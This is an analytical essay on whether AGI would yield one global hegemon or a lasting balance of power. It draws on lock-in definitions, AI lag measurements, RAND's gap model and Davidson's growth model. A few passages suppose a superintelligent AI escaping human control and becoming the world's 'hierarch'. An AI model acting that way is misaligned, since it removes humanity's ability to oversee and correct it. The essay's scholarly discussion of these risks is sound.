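# After AGI: one global hegemon or a lasting balance of power, and which would be locked in

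## What the question is and what would count as each outcome

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Several American companies are openly trying to build something close to it (Patell and Guest, *Demonstrating Restraint*, 2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, predicts in *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, that AI will soon be powerful enough to alter the balance of power among nations. As a result, one state, company or alliance might come to dominate the world, or several powers might each keep a share of power that the others cannot take. Either arrangement might last far longer than any previous political order.

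In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes three routes from AGI to control that lasts indefinitely. A single dominant power could write a constitution and have AI systems enforce it. A country without world dominance could do the same within its own borders, which would shape the long-run future if the country later became dominant or kept a stable share of global power. Or two countries could bind each other by treaty, if each could verify that the other's military and police AI would obey the treaty.

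The imposed constitution would arise in a world with one dominant power, and the treaty in a world with at least two, but a country that has locked in its own regime could end up in either. This case, national lock-in, determines what the country will be like, but not how much of the world it will control. So AI's ability to make institutions durable is not a reason to expect a single dominant power. MacAskill starts by assuming one only to make the mechanism vivid, and drops the assumption a few lines later.

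### AGI and the intelligence explosion

The demanding definition of AGI above comes from Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires only that a system match the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) requires it to match the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical work. The difference matters here because rulers have always depended on people who could refuse them. A government whose AI drafts better laws than any lawyer but cannot patrol a street or run a munitions plant still needs soldiers and workers, but it would no longer need them if AI could also do those jobs for less than a soldier's pay. Rendall and colleagues mention that a few researchers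 think AGI has already arrived, which is much easier to defend if only cognitive tasks count.

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI does the research that improves AI, so that progress speeds itself up. Rendall and colleagues think the world is arguably in the early stages of one, given how much AI engineering is now done with coding agents. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such a period to pack a century of technological progress into a decade or less, and they illustrate the pace by compressing the years 1925 to 2025 into ten. On that timeline, physicists would discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test a bomb about 200 days later, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours.

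If technology advances at ten times the normal speed, a state one year behind the leader is behind by what would be ten years of progress at today's pace. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues fairly reply that inventions must still go through procurement and production before anyone can use them, so designing ten years' worth of weapons in one year does not by itself equip an army.

### Advantage, hegemon, singleton

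A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other means large enough to allow complete world domination. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggest that a project with such a lead might automate more than 99% of the economy, disarm every other military without bloodshed, or seize the resources of space and keep everyone else away from them. They admit that this is speculative. Patell and Guest are more doubtful, because many difficult technical conditions would have to hold at once for a would-be dominator to reduce the expected damage from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, below a disastrous level.

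The advantage is a capacity that a government could have without using. A hegemon is a state, company, alliance or world government that no rival or coalition of rivals can effectively resist. A country that had disarmed all the other nuclear powers would be one. By this strict definition, the United States was not a hegemon in the 1990s, because Russia could still have destroyed it.

The word "singleton" is broader. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses it for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine would qualify, as would a moral code that everyone follows because its followers reward one another for doing so. A government of the whole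 Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

Because this definition is so broad, a singleton can exist without a hegemon. Suppose that two powers sign a treaty and fix their borders for good by handing its enforcement to AI systems that neither can alter. Each keeps its territory and its own laws, and neither dominates the other. Yet the treaty system can suppress threats and allocate territory, so it looks like a singleton by Bostrom's test. This world is better described as a lasting balance of power, meaning that two or more powers keep their independence and their shares indefinitely. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, but that is not an estimate of the chance of a hegemon, because it covers too many arrangements that lack one.

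A balance of power can also last without a treaty if conquest isn't worthwhile. Under defence-dominance, holding territory or resources is much easier than taking them. Castles and the trenches of the First World War once gave defenders this advantage, but as MacAskill points out, attackers eventually found technologies that removed it. That could stop happening at technological maturity, the point at which nearly every possible important technology has been invented. If defenders still have the advantage when there are no better weapons left to invent, they can keep what they hold. MacAskill suggests that a star system might be so hard to capture across interstellar distances that whoever settles it first holds it for good.

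### What "locked in" means

Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in by what an informed observer could predict. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial probability afterwards. The observer knows much more than anyone does now, as though from having watched millions of civilisations like ours, but still treats things like the weather as chance. Human extinction is a lock-in event on this definition. They are most concerned with the lock-in of values, where all powerful actors come to hold values from a much narrower set than before and are very unlikely ever to adopt others. This lock-in need not be eternal to interest them, but it must last at least millions of years.

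The philosopher Toby Ord had used the term differently. For him, lock-in occurs when key aspects of civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change", a phrase quoted by Finnveden and colleagues. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes by what people get locked into: a world with no humans, a world with no civilisation, or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form. It is unclear for whom change must be almost impossible. Suppose a state's citizens are AI systems that their makers designed to approve of the regime. They could vote the government out tomorrow, but they never will. Nothing is locked in if the test is what people are able to do, but an observer who predicts what will happen would say the matter was settled when the makers chose their design.

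Finnveden and colleagues concede that their definition does not distinguish a ruler who rashly freezes a first guess about the good society from a people who have reflected for so long that they are unlikely to change their minds, though they would still listen to an argument. Saying that the ruler has done something worse requires a further standard.

MacAskill accepts their definition as the best available but prefers the term "path-dependence", for two reasons. First, nobody can say exactly how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant", so "lock-in" becomes a name for a large amount of predictable path-dependence. Second, "lock-in" suggests that society stays in the same state. If either the United States or China became the hegemon after an intelligence explosion, the system of government might change beyond recognition over the following centuries, but it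 could still matter enormously which country had become the hegemon. He therefore looks for an effect that could easily not have happened, that lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that changes how good one should expect the future to be.

A claim that hegemony "would be locked in" is incomplete until we know which feature is supposed to last: the fact that there is one power, the identity of that power, or the values it started with. MacAskill cares mainly about the values. A hegemon might dissolve itself after a hundred years and leave its values in place everywhere, or rule for a million years and change its values repeatedly.

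### Number of powers and permanence are different questions

How many powers there are and whether the arrangement lasts are separate matters, and all four combinations are possible.

| | The arrangement passes | The arrangement lasts |
|---|---|---|
| **One power** | A coalition governs the world under a charter with an expiry date | A hegemon has AI systems enforce its constitution indefinitely |
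| **Several powers** | The United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War | Independent groups settle space in different directions and can never again unite |

MacAskill and Hadshar have proposed a temporary world government. They argue that if the first AGI project might become a de facto world government, its members should agree at the outset to renegotiate its structure after a set number of years, as members of the satellite organisation Intelsat once did. A body with no rivals might not honour such a clause, but hegemony doesn't have to be permanent by definition. History has only approximate examples of temporary hegemony. According to Fair Observer's *Is the Deep State Really That Fearful of Multipolarity?* (2026), nearly all serious observers think the "unipolar moment" that followed the Soviet collapse is over, though the piece is a reply to a *Foreign Affairs* article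 that disagrees. A regime's own hopes of permanence are also weak evidence that it will last. Finnveden and colleagues note that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted only twelve years.

The permanent division in the table is one of their own examples of a lock-in event. If many independent groups send out waves of colonists in different directions, global coordination may become permanently infeasible, even if nobody intended it. Permanent division is a weaker result than a lasting balance of power. It guarantees that there will always be more than one power, but not that each keeps what it has, since neighbouring settlements could still conquer one another unless defence-dominance also held.

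Writers often treat the two questions as one. Patell and Guest, following an earlier definition, describe a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes and "to sustain that position indefinitely". They later observe that America's adversaries might expect its advantage to be only temporary. The observation is sensible, but a temporary decisive strategic advantage is a contradiction under their definition. Leaving permanence out of the definition, as MacAskill and Hadshar do, and asking for separate evidence of it is better.

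The same problem affects forecasts. A forum essay, *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, gives about 17% to a unipolar outcome, 25% to a multipolar one and 58% to existential catastrophe, in which humanity is destroyed or loses all power. "Unipolar" means that one nation uses a decisive advantage to control the course of the future, and "multipolar" means that no nation has such an advantage until at least the end of this century. Both labels therefore include a claim about duration, and the scheme has no category for a hegemony that fades after thirty years. One of the multipolar scenarios also doesn't fit the essay's definition, because a nation gains a decisive advantage and then gives it up.

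The figures rest on a two-thirds chance that the leading project tries for dominance. They give such an attempt a one-in-four chance of avoiding catastrophe, against three in four for a multipolar attempt. On these assumptions, 40% of the futures that avoid catastrophe are unipolar. The share would be 67% if both kinds of attempt were equally safe. The apparent lean towards several powers therefore comes mostly from a judgement about how dangerous racing is, and is little evidence of whether a leader could dominate.

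### Who the hegemon could be

A company may well build AGI first, but MacAskill and Hadshar think it the least likely candidate for world rule. Its government starts with far more hard power, can monitor the company, and can take it over once the danger is clear. A single state has no government above it, but other states could threaten war or withhold essential parts of the chip supply to get access to the technology. An alliance is less vulnerable to both threats because it has more force and fewer potential enemies, and could include the whole semiconductor supply chain. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has hoped for something like this, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his suggestion that democracies may be able to turn superiority in AI into "a durable advantage". A world government could develop from such an alliance or from an agreement among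 all the major powers.

A much smaller group may control any of these. MacAskill and Hadshar expect autocracy as the likely result if a company aligned its AGI to its chief executive. Even with a board formally in charge, they see a major risk that the executive would outwit or ignore it. One person could likewise control a hegemonic state through a very large number of loyal machines.

The remaining candidate for hegemon is an AI. Scholars of international relations call the present system anarchy because no authority stands above states. Rendall and colleagues argue that a state with a decisive advantage could replace anarchy with hierarchy, and that a superintelligent AI that escaped human control might itself become the "hierarch". There would then be a hegemon, but it would no longer matter much which country had been ahead.

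### The order in which to judge

A hegemon needs a lead, so it is natural to estimate the length of that lead first. MacAskill expects one country or coalition to pull far ahead of all others, because in an intelligence explosion even a small lead could soon become decisive. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cautions that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, since a state that had it would still need effective and worthwhile ways to turn it into wealth and power. Most of the disagreement about hegemony lies between those two positions.

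Much depends on whether a lead is self-reinforcing. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* uses its title phrase for a regime in which the gap widens until the follower can no longer contest the leader's position, as distinct from a transient lead. If gaps do widen, the next questions are whether a single economy could outgrow the rest of the world combined, and whether rivals could first stop it by threats, theft or sabotage. A further question is whether one power could take most of the resources in space, since that might end a balance that had held on Earth.

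That has to be settled before it is useful to ask what would make either arrangement last, and that question has to be answered before judging which would be better. Twenty years under a bad hegemon would be a familiar kind of calamity, one that people have recovered from before, but a million years would be unlike anything they have experienced.

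## How long a lead in AI lasts and when it grows by itself

During 2026, the best AI models that anyone can download were roughly four to seven months behind the best ones that companies keep on their own servers. The downloadable models are called open-weight because their developers publish the weights, the numbers produced by training. *Open-weight models*, a running collection of measurements by the research group Epoch AI, gives an average lag of four months between January and May, and a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity in October. The strongest open-weight models, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, come from China and the strongest closed ones from the United States, so the lag is also a rough measure of how far China's models are behind American ones. It leaves out how many chips each country has to run them on, which may matter more.

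Whether the gap is growing depends on the test. Epoch AI's overall average was three months in October 2025, so by that measure the followers have fallen slightly further behind. In hacking skills, the gap appears to have narrowed. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), finds GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro about level with closed models released four to seven months before them, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The size of the gap also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* pools 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public questions but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private figure is probably more accurate.

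Epoch AI equates the four-month lag with 8 points on its capability index, about the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The follower is weaker but still capable. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet sent to users into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

Differences among the leading American companies are easier to see in their finances than in their models. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts OpenAI's revenue growth at three to four times a year and Anthropic's at ten times. If both rates held for one more year, Anthropic's revenue would roughly triple relative to OpenAI's. Todd leaves open whether Anthropic can sustain that growth once it has most of the market. Revenue is a poor measure of whose model is better, but it pays for chips that help to make the next model.

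### The same lag is worth more when progress is faster

The best evidence that a leading company is speeding up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the conclusions (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds its own successor). METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and thinks that AI's help with the research probably explains most of it.

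Suppose a leader starts making two years' worth of progress each year. A rival six months behind, who speeds up in the same way on reaching the same point, stays six months behind. But the leader now makes what used to be a year's progress in six months, so the rival's models end up twice as far behind in capability. If the rival doesn't speed up at all, the time lag grows too. After a year it is nine months, and the capability gap has tripled.

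The size of this acceleration is less certain than the headline figure suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The drop may mean that Anthropic is accelerating while its competitors are not, and so is pulling away. Or Anthropic may have spent part of the year catching up with a frontier that others had set, in which case some of its acceleration is the normal speed of a company that can see what others have already done.

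Comparisons of released models may also understate the lead. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the speed-up comes from internal models Anthropic has not released, and that it finished training three of them between July and October. Staff with access to the most capable one reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, a much larger gain than the doubling of progress. Either people overrate how much the tools help them, or most of the time saved on individual tasks is taken up by parts of the work that AI hasn't sped up. METR itself finds such reports hard to interpret.

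Anthropic is trying to protect its lead by keeping its methods secret. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said publishing exactly what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Secrecy slows the spread of these methods but doesn't stop it, because rivals can still hire Anthropic's staff, study its products and discover the same tricks independently.

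### Whether one project could run away from the rest

Before any of these models existed, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, and the economist Robin Hanson debated runaway leads at length on a blog in 2008. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve its own design might go from modest to overwhelming ability so quickly that its project would overtake everyone else. Hanson expected progress to come from many small improvements, made in different places and widely shared, so that no single project would get far ahead.

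Both sides tended to treat the suddenness of progress as the deciding question. Daniel Kokotajlo disputed that in 2019, arguing, according to RAND's summary, that a decisive advantage could emerge even if progress was gradual and continuous. This could happen, for example, if rivals stayed some months behind while monthly progress increased, because the same lag would then mean a larger gap in capability.

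In August 2026 the dispute came up again, this time over Anthropic. Gavin Baker, a technology investor at Atreides Management, said on a podcast that several people he trusted had heard Dario Amodei suggest that Anthropic might one day be the only private company left in the world, alongside governments. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic called this completely false, and Baker withdrew the claim (Xataka, *La IA tiende a concentrar el poder*). Douglas added that AI is currently the most competitive market in the world, and that the same critics say both that Anthropic has no lasting advantage and that it might swallow everything (瓦砾村夫, *达里奥称Anthropic可能成为全球唯一公司，马斯克回应*, 2026). Amodei also replied, but David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, complained that the reply never addressed what Amodei was supposed to have said (reprinted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei defends AI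 warnings*, 2026). Anthropic's head of communications had denied the alleged remark outright.

The remark is hearsay, so it is very weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders expect. Amodei's reply is more useful because it contains an argument. The Tribune's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei rejects claim AI regulation would concentrate power* reports his view that AI inherently tends to concentrate power, since advanced models need so much computing. He thinks open weights help somewhat, but that a free model is most useful to whoever has the most chips to run it on. If he is right, the leader is further ahead of its rivals than the four-to-seven-month lag in models suggests, because two countries with the same model but very different numbers of chips would have very different numbers of AI workers.

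*On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* argues that an actor becomes a hegemon if its power becomes self-sustaining before those it threatens can recognise the danger, agree among themselves and act. It therefore argues that the same transition is much less likely to produce a hegemon if it takes ten years. A reader replied that copies of one AI could probably coordinate far better than people, or AIs from different companies, can. Large organisations have always lost much of the advantage of their size to internal coordination, and an organisation of copies might avoid this loss.

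That reply raises a worry that seems to me too obvious to ignore, but the essay starts by attributing to Anthropic's staff a belief they deny holding, and it never specifies the threshold at which a lead starts to grow by itself. Without that threshold, we can't tell whether a company growing tenfold a year is close to it or is only growing quickly for a year.

### RAND's model of three gaps

Tobias Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage*, written for RAND, defines the threshold exactly, using a model of two blocs, a leader and a follower. Each bloc produces a single good from capital, human labour and AI labour, and AI can replace people in any task. One unit of AI labour is worth between 1 and 16 units of human labour.

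Sytsma tracks three gaps between the blocs. The technology gap, Δx, is how much better the leader's technology is. The deployment gap, Δz, is how much more widely the leader has put AI to work in its economy. The hardware gap, Δh, is how much more capacity the leader has for running AI. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so a gap of 0 means parity, a gap of 1 means the leader is about 2.7 times ahead, and a 100-fold lead is a gap of about 4.6. The gap in income per head, Δy, depends on the technology and deployment gaps and on how much capital each bloc has. When investment responds quickly and capital costs the same in both blocs, Δy equals Δx + Δz.

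Three equations describe how fast the gaps change each year:

d(Δx)/dt = φ + λx·Δx + β·(the smaller of Δz and Δh)

d(Δz)/dt = ξ + ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ·(the amount by which Δz exceeds Δh, if it does)

d(Δh)/dt = ψ + μ·Δy + λh·Δh

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start. They fade after a set number of months, leaving only the feedbacks.

In the technology equation, λx is the rate at which a technology gap grows or shrinks on its own. If it is negative, the follower catches up by copying and learning, and at −0.14 half the gap closes in about five years. If it is positive, better AI helps the leader build still better AI and the gap widens, which is how the model represents an intelligence explosion. The term β represents learning by doing, in which a bloc that runs more AI learns more about how to improve it. The equation takes the smaller of the deployment and hardware gaps because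 only AI that is running counts.

In the deployment equation, ρ is the rate at which better technology leads to wider use, and λz is the rate at which the follower's adoption closes the gap. The τ term limits deployment when the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware can run. In the hardware equation, μ measures how strongly extra income turns into extra hardware, and λh is the rate at which a hardware lead shrinks.

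### How a gap can widen without an intelligence explosion

Suppose that λx is negative, so that technology leaks steadily to the follower, and that hardware is plentiful. It is tempting to conclude that the leader must lose its lead. But a technology gap produces a deployment gap, at rate ρ, and the deployment gap produces more technology, at rate β. The lead grows if this loop adds more than copying and catch-up remove. In symbols, the condition is

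βρ > λxλz.

We can see where it comes from by holding the technology gap at 1. The deployment gap then widens until catch-up cancels the gain, which happens at ρ/|λz|. A deployment gap of that size adds βρ/|λz| to the technology gap each year, while copying removes |λx|. If the addition is larger, the technology gap rises.

In the set of parameters that RAND calls the development flywheel, all three gaps decay quickly on their own, at −0.2, so each would halve in about three and a half years. The feedbacks are very strong, with β and ρ both at 0.9. The gap diverges because the left side of the condition, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, is far above the right side, 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

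When hardware is scarce, the leader can only use as much AI as it has capacity to run, so the loop has to pass through money. A lead brings in income, income buys hardware, hardware runs more AI, and running more AI improves the technology. The gap then widens if

βμ > λx(λh + μ).

The right side includes μ because hardware also raises income directly, and that income buys more hardware. A hardware lead therefore shrinks more slowly than λh alone would imply.

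In the parameter set RAND calls the stable gap, all the decay rates are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With scarce hardware, the left side is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 and the right side is −0.15 × (−0.15 + 0.05) = 0.015. Decay is stronger, so the blocs converge, but extremely slowly. The last part of the gap takes about 32 years to halve, which is why RAND can describe the same case as a persistent asymmetry over its 20-year horizon. A follower would have a hard time telling that it was catching up.

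RAND presents two more sets of parameters. In the "scaling wall" set, AI stops improving much and the feedbacks are weak. In the "intelligence explosion" set, λx is +0.1. Applying both conditions to all four sets gives the following results.

| Parameter set | Hardware plentiful: βρ against λxλz | Hardware scarce: βμ against λx(λh + μ) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 < 0.0625 | 0.0005 < 0.06 | Converges either way |
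| Stable gap | 0.08 > 0.0225 | 0.01 < 0.015 | Converges only if hardware is scarce |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 > 0.04 | 0.09 > 0.02 | Diverges either way |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.01 > −0.01 | 0.015 > 0.005 | Diverges either way |

In the stable gap row, the rates of copying and learning are the same in both columns, but the lead fades if chips are scarce and grows if they aren't. The follower in that case is therefore better off if the shortage continues. In the flywheel row, the lead grows in both columns, but when chips are scarce the log gap doubles about every four and a half years instead of every year.

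If investment is slow, so that factories and power stations take years to follow a rise in productivity, the income gap opens later, but RAND shows that it still opens in the same direction. The delay helps the follower only if it uses the time to change one of the other terms.

### What the simulations found

Since nobody knows the true values, RAND ran 4,000 simulations that drew them at random from wide ranges. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment was either fast or slow. At the top of the range, a 24-month head start makes the leader about seven times better in a given dimension before the feedbacks take over.

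About 20% of the runs converged, and that share hardly changed with the length of the head start. The blocs ended up further apart when the head start was longer and investment was faster. With a three-month head start and slow investment, 39% of runs reached a 100-fold gap in income per head within 20 years, compared with 62% with a 24-month head start and fast investment. In the model, the length of a lead affects how large the gap becomes, but whether it grows at all depends on the feedbacks.

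A 100-fold gap after 20 years means the leader's income grew about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. At a high rate of reinvestment, the leader would spend as much on AI hardware each year as the follower's whole economy produced in ten years. RAND tried other cut-offs and found that they made little difference.

Between 16% and 38% of runs, depending on the scenario, diverged without reaching the 100-fold mark, leaving the leader on average only 30% richer after 20 years. RAND still classes these as decisive economic advantages because the gap is growing. But a 30% lead is far from dominance, and it could change considerably over the next 20 years.

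Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% had a positive λx. Another 80 reached it through the loop from income to hardware, and only two through the pure flywheel. The pure flywheel is rare because deployment soon outgrows the available hardware, and further growth then requires buying more. Runs with an intelligence explosion took about ten years on average to reach that gap, and the others took longer.

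RAND also asked whether a follower that had fallen five-fold behind could still avoid a 100-fold gap. The more forceful policy, full-stack denial, combines controls on advanced chips with measures that keep the leader from turning income into new capacity. Its strong version prevented 93% of the 100-fold gaps that arose without an intelligence explosion, though only about 80 runs fell into that group. With an intelligence explosion, it prevented 12% of the gaps and delayed the rest by little more than a year. Limiting the leader's access to third markets did worse in both groups. Starting strong denial at the earliest trigger point raised the share of gaps prevented in the intelligence explosion group to about a quarter.

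These results sound like a finding about policy, but they partly restate how RAND defined the policy. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, and the simulations draw λx from values as high as 0.5. Subtracting 0.06 from such a number seldom makes it negative, so the gap goes on feeding itself. A policy that cut deeper into the leader's research would do better in the model, and whether any real policy could do so is something the model can't tell us. Nor does it explain how a follower would come to control the chips that the leader depends on. (Force and sabotage are another matter, and the model leaves them out.)

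### Why the shares are not probabilities

RAND warns against reading the results as an 80% chance that a lead in AI grows by itself. The results depend partly on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The simulations draw λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and five-eighths of that range is above zero, so about 62% of the runs assume from the start that AI progress is self-reinforcing and that the leader gets the benefit.

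Those runs cannot converge, because when λx is positive and λz is negative, their product is negative, and βρ exceeds it whatever β and ρ are. The condition for scarce hardware gives the same result, because within RAND's ranges income never buys hardware fast enough to make λh + μ positive. The roughly 20% of runs that converge must therefore all come from the 38% in which λx is negative, which means more than half of that group converges.

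In the model, about 78% of runs reach a 100-fold gap if AI progress adds to the leader's own lead, and about 5% do if it doesn't. Averaging these figures according to the width of an interval that RAND chose provides no information about the real world.

Even the second answer depends a good deal on the ranges. RAND says that β and ρ have no empirical precedent, and draws each from 0 to 1. When λx is negative and hardware is scarce, the two sides of the condition are almost equal on average, at about 0.026 for growth and 0.028 for decay, so one would expect a roughly even split between convergence and divergence. A different guess about learning by doing would shift that split.

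The outcome then depends on whether λx is positive or negative. RAND calculates its upper limit for λx from the current logarithmic rate of improvement in AI software, which is 1.4 a year, or a doubling every six months. It assumes that automated research makes this progress four times faster, which adds three times the current rate. It also assumes that half of the extra progress counts towards general technology, and that a quarter of that half remains as a lead after rivals have copied what they can. Multiplying 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 gives a little over 0.5. With METR's doubling in place of the fourfold speed-up, the result would be about 0.18. That is still positive, but only because of the assumption that a quarter of the gain remains after copying, for which RAND offers no measurement.

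I

would be too quick, in any case, to use such a figure for λx. A leader that is faster than its rival by a fixed amount adds the same amount to the log gap every year. A positive λx means something stronger: the wider the gap already is, the faster it widens. RAND's calculation gives a speed, and the model then uses it as a feedback. The two coincide only when the log gap happens to be 1.

The capability gap between two blocs is roughly the follower's lag in time multiplied by the speed of progress. If progress keeps accelerating and the follower stays six months behind, the gap grows with the speed of progress, which is the self-widening that a positive λx describes. To keep the gap from widening, the follower must shorten its lag at least as fast as progress accelerates.

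The evidence leans slightly towards a widening gap. In cybersecurity, the lag fell by about a third between AISI's two periods. That is almost exactly enough to keep the distance constant at the lower estimate of acceleration, a factor of 1.4, which includes several companies' models. On Epoch AI's overall index, the lag rose from three months to four, so at the same acceleration the distance would have grown by more than 80%. With METR's central estimate for Anthropic alone, the distance grew on both measures. These figures cover different tasks and barely a year, and the acceleration estimates include models that the lag estimates do not. One strong open-weight release could reverse this result.

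Other simplifications affect the size of the result more than its direction. The equations are linear, so a growing gap grows without limit. RAND accepts that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the gap could instead level off at a very large but finite size. The model also leaves out explicit trade between the blocs, alliances, and AI systems that escape control. RAND finds that if AI replaced people only imperfectly, the timing would change but a decisive advantage would still be possible.

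The gap is in income per head, but total output pays for armies. If the follower had four times the leader's population, a 100-fold gap per head would be a 25-fold gap in total output, which is still enormous. RAND does not claim that a decisive economic advantage lets the leader coerce anyone, or that the advantage is permanent.

### What to monitor

RAND advises governments to watch how strong the feedback loops are and to worry less about which laboratory reaches a given milestone first. Its three indicators are how quickly AI use is spreading through an economy, how heavily the leader reinvests in hardware, and how much running AI at scale improves the next generation of AI.

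Revenue is a crude guide to how widely AI is used. By Todd's figures, the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 he covers. But the model depends on the difference between blocs, so a rise in use everywhere would not change Δz. Similarly, a boom in data centres is a sign of divergence only if the leader's capacity grows faster than the follower's, and does so because the leader's AI is earning money. Investors' enthusiasm would count as part of the head start, which fades.

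Learning by doing is the hardest to observe and may be changing most. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) expects closed laboratories to pull ahead by continuously training their models on user feedback, which is hard for developers who give their models away for others to run. In RAND's terms, that would raise β, which appears on the growth side of both conditions. The gap could then widen even if a follower copied the leader's published methods as quickly as before. The companies hold nearly all the data that would show whether this is happening.

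## Whether the leading economy could outgrow the rest of the world

RAND's model compares a leader with a single follower and doesn't cover what the leader's wealth would let it do. Tom Davidson addresses that question in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He asks whether one country could come to produce more than 99% of world output just by growing faster, and so gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. His conclusions are tentative, and he deliberately excludes the possibility that other countries would use force to stop it.

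### Growth that rises with size

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. If every economy grows at the same constant rate, their relative sizes stay the same. The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one, and it would still be eight times the size after a century of equal growth.

Davidson expects AGI to change this. Today a government or a company can buy machines, but it can't quickly turn extra income into extra workers. Once AI and robots do the work, a country could use its output to build more of them, they would produce more output, and the growth rate would rise as the economy gets bigger.

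The simplest equation with this property makes the growth rate proportional to output. If Y is output and k is a constant, then

dY/dt = kY²

Dividing both sides by Y² and integrating from a starting output of Y0 gives

1/Y(t) = 1/Y0 − kt, or equivalently Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t).

In the first form, the reciprocal of output falls at the same rate, k, for every economy. The larger economy starts with the smaller reciprocal, so its reciprocal reaches zero first, at t = 1/(kY0), when its output becomes infinite.

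Take k = 1 and two blocs that neither trade with each other nor copy from each other, with outputs of 0.6 and 0.4.

| Time | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 69% |
| 1.6 | 15 | 1.11 | 93% |
| 1.65 | 60 | 1.18 | 98% |

If the larger bloc starts out growing at 3% a year, one unit of time is 20 years. The bloc's share rises by only nine percentage points in the first 20 years, when the two rich blocs would seem to be drifting apart slowly, but it reaches 93% after 32 years and 98% after 33.

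The smaller bloc stays about 17 years behind, but as with the lag between AI models, the same delay means a larger gap in output when growth is faster. In Davidson's own example, the leader's economy is 50% bigger than its rival's, which puts it about 14 years ahead at 3% growth. If output eventually doubles every two years, a 14-year lead is seven doublings, so the leader is 128 times as large and produces over 99% of their combined output.

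### How fast growth would have to become

Infinite output is impossible, so the equation must fail at some point. Toby Ord examines where such equations fail in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which is about AI that improves AI but uses the same family of equations. Each round of a feedback loop takes some time, which Ord calls the generation time. A quantity can reach infinity by a fixed date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before then. They would fit if the first round took six months, the second three, the third six weeks and so on, since the total never exceeds a year. Ord thinks it very unlikely that real generation times can shrink towards zero like this. If they have a minimum, growth could plausibly speed up for a while, settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off.

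Factories that build factories would presumably have a minimum generation time too, which limits how far the leader can pull away. Once both blocs are growing at the top speed, the ratio between them stops changing. In the example above, the larger bloc's share stalls at about 76% if the minimum doubling time for output is ten years, and at 91% if it is five. When the leader reaches the limits of technology and stops growing, the others catch up, as Davidson accepts, unless the leader has already taken most of the resources in space.

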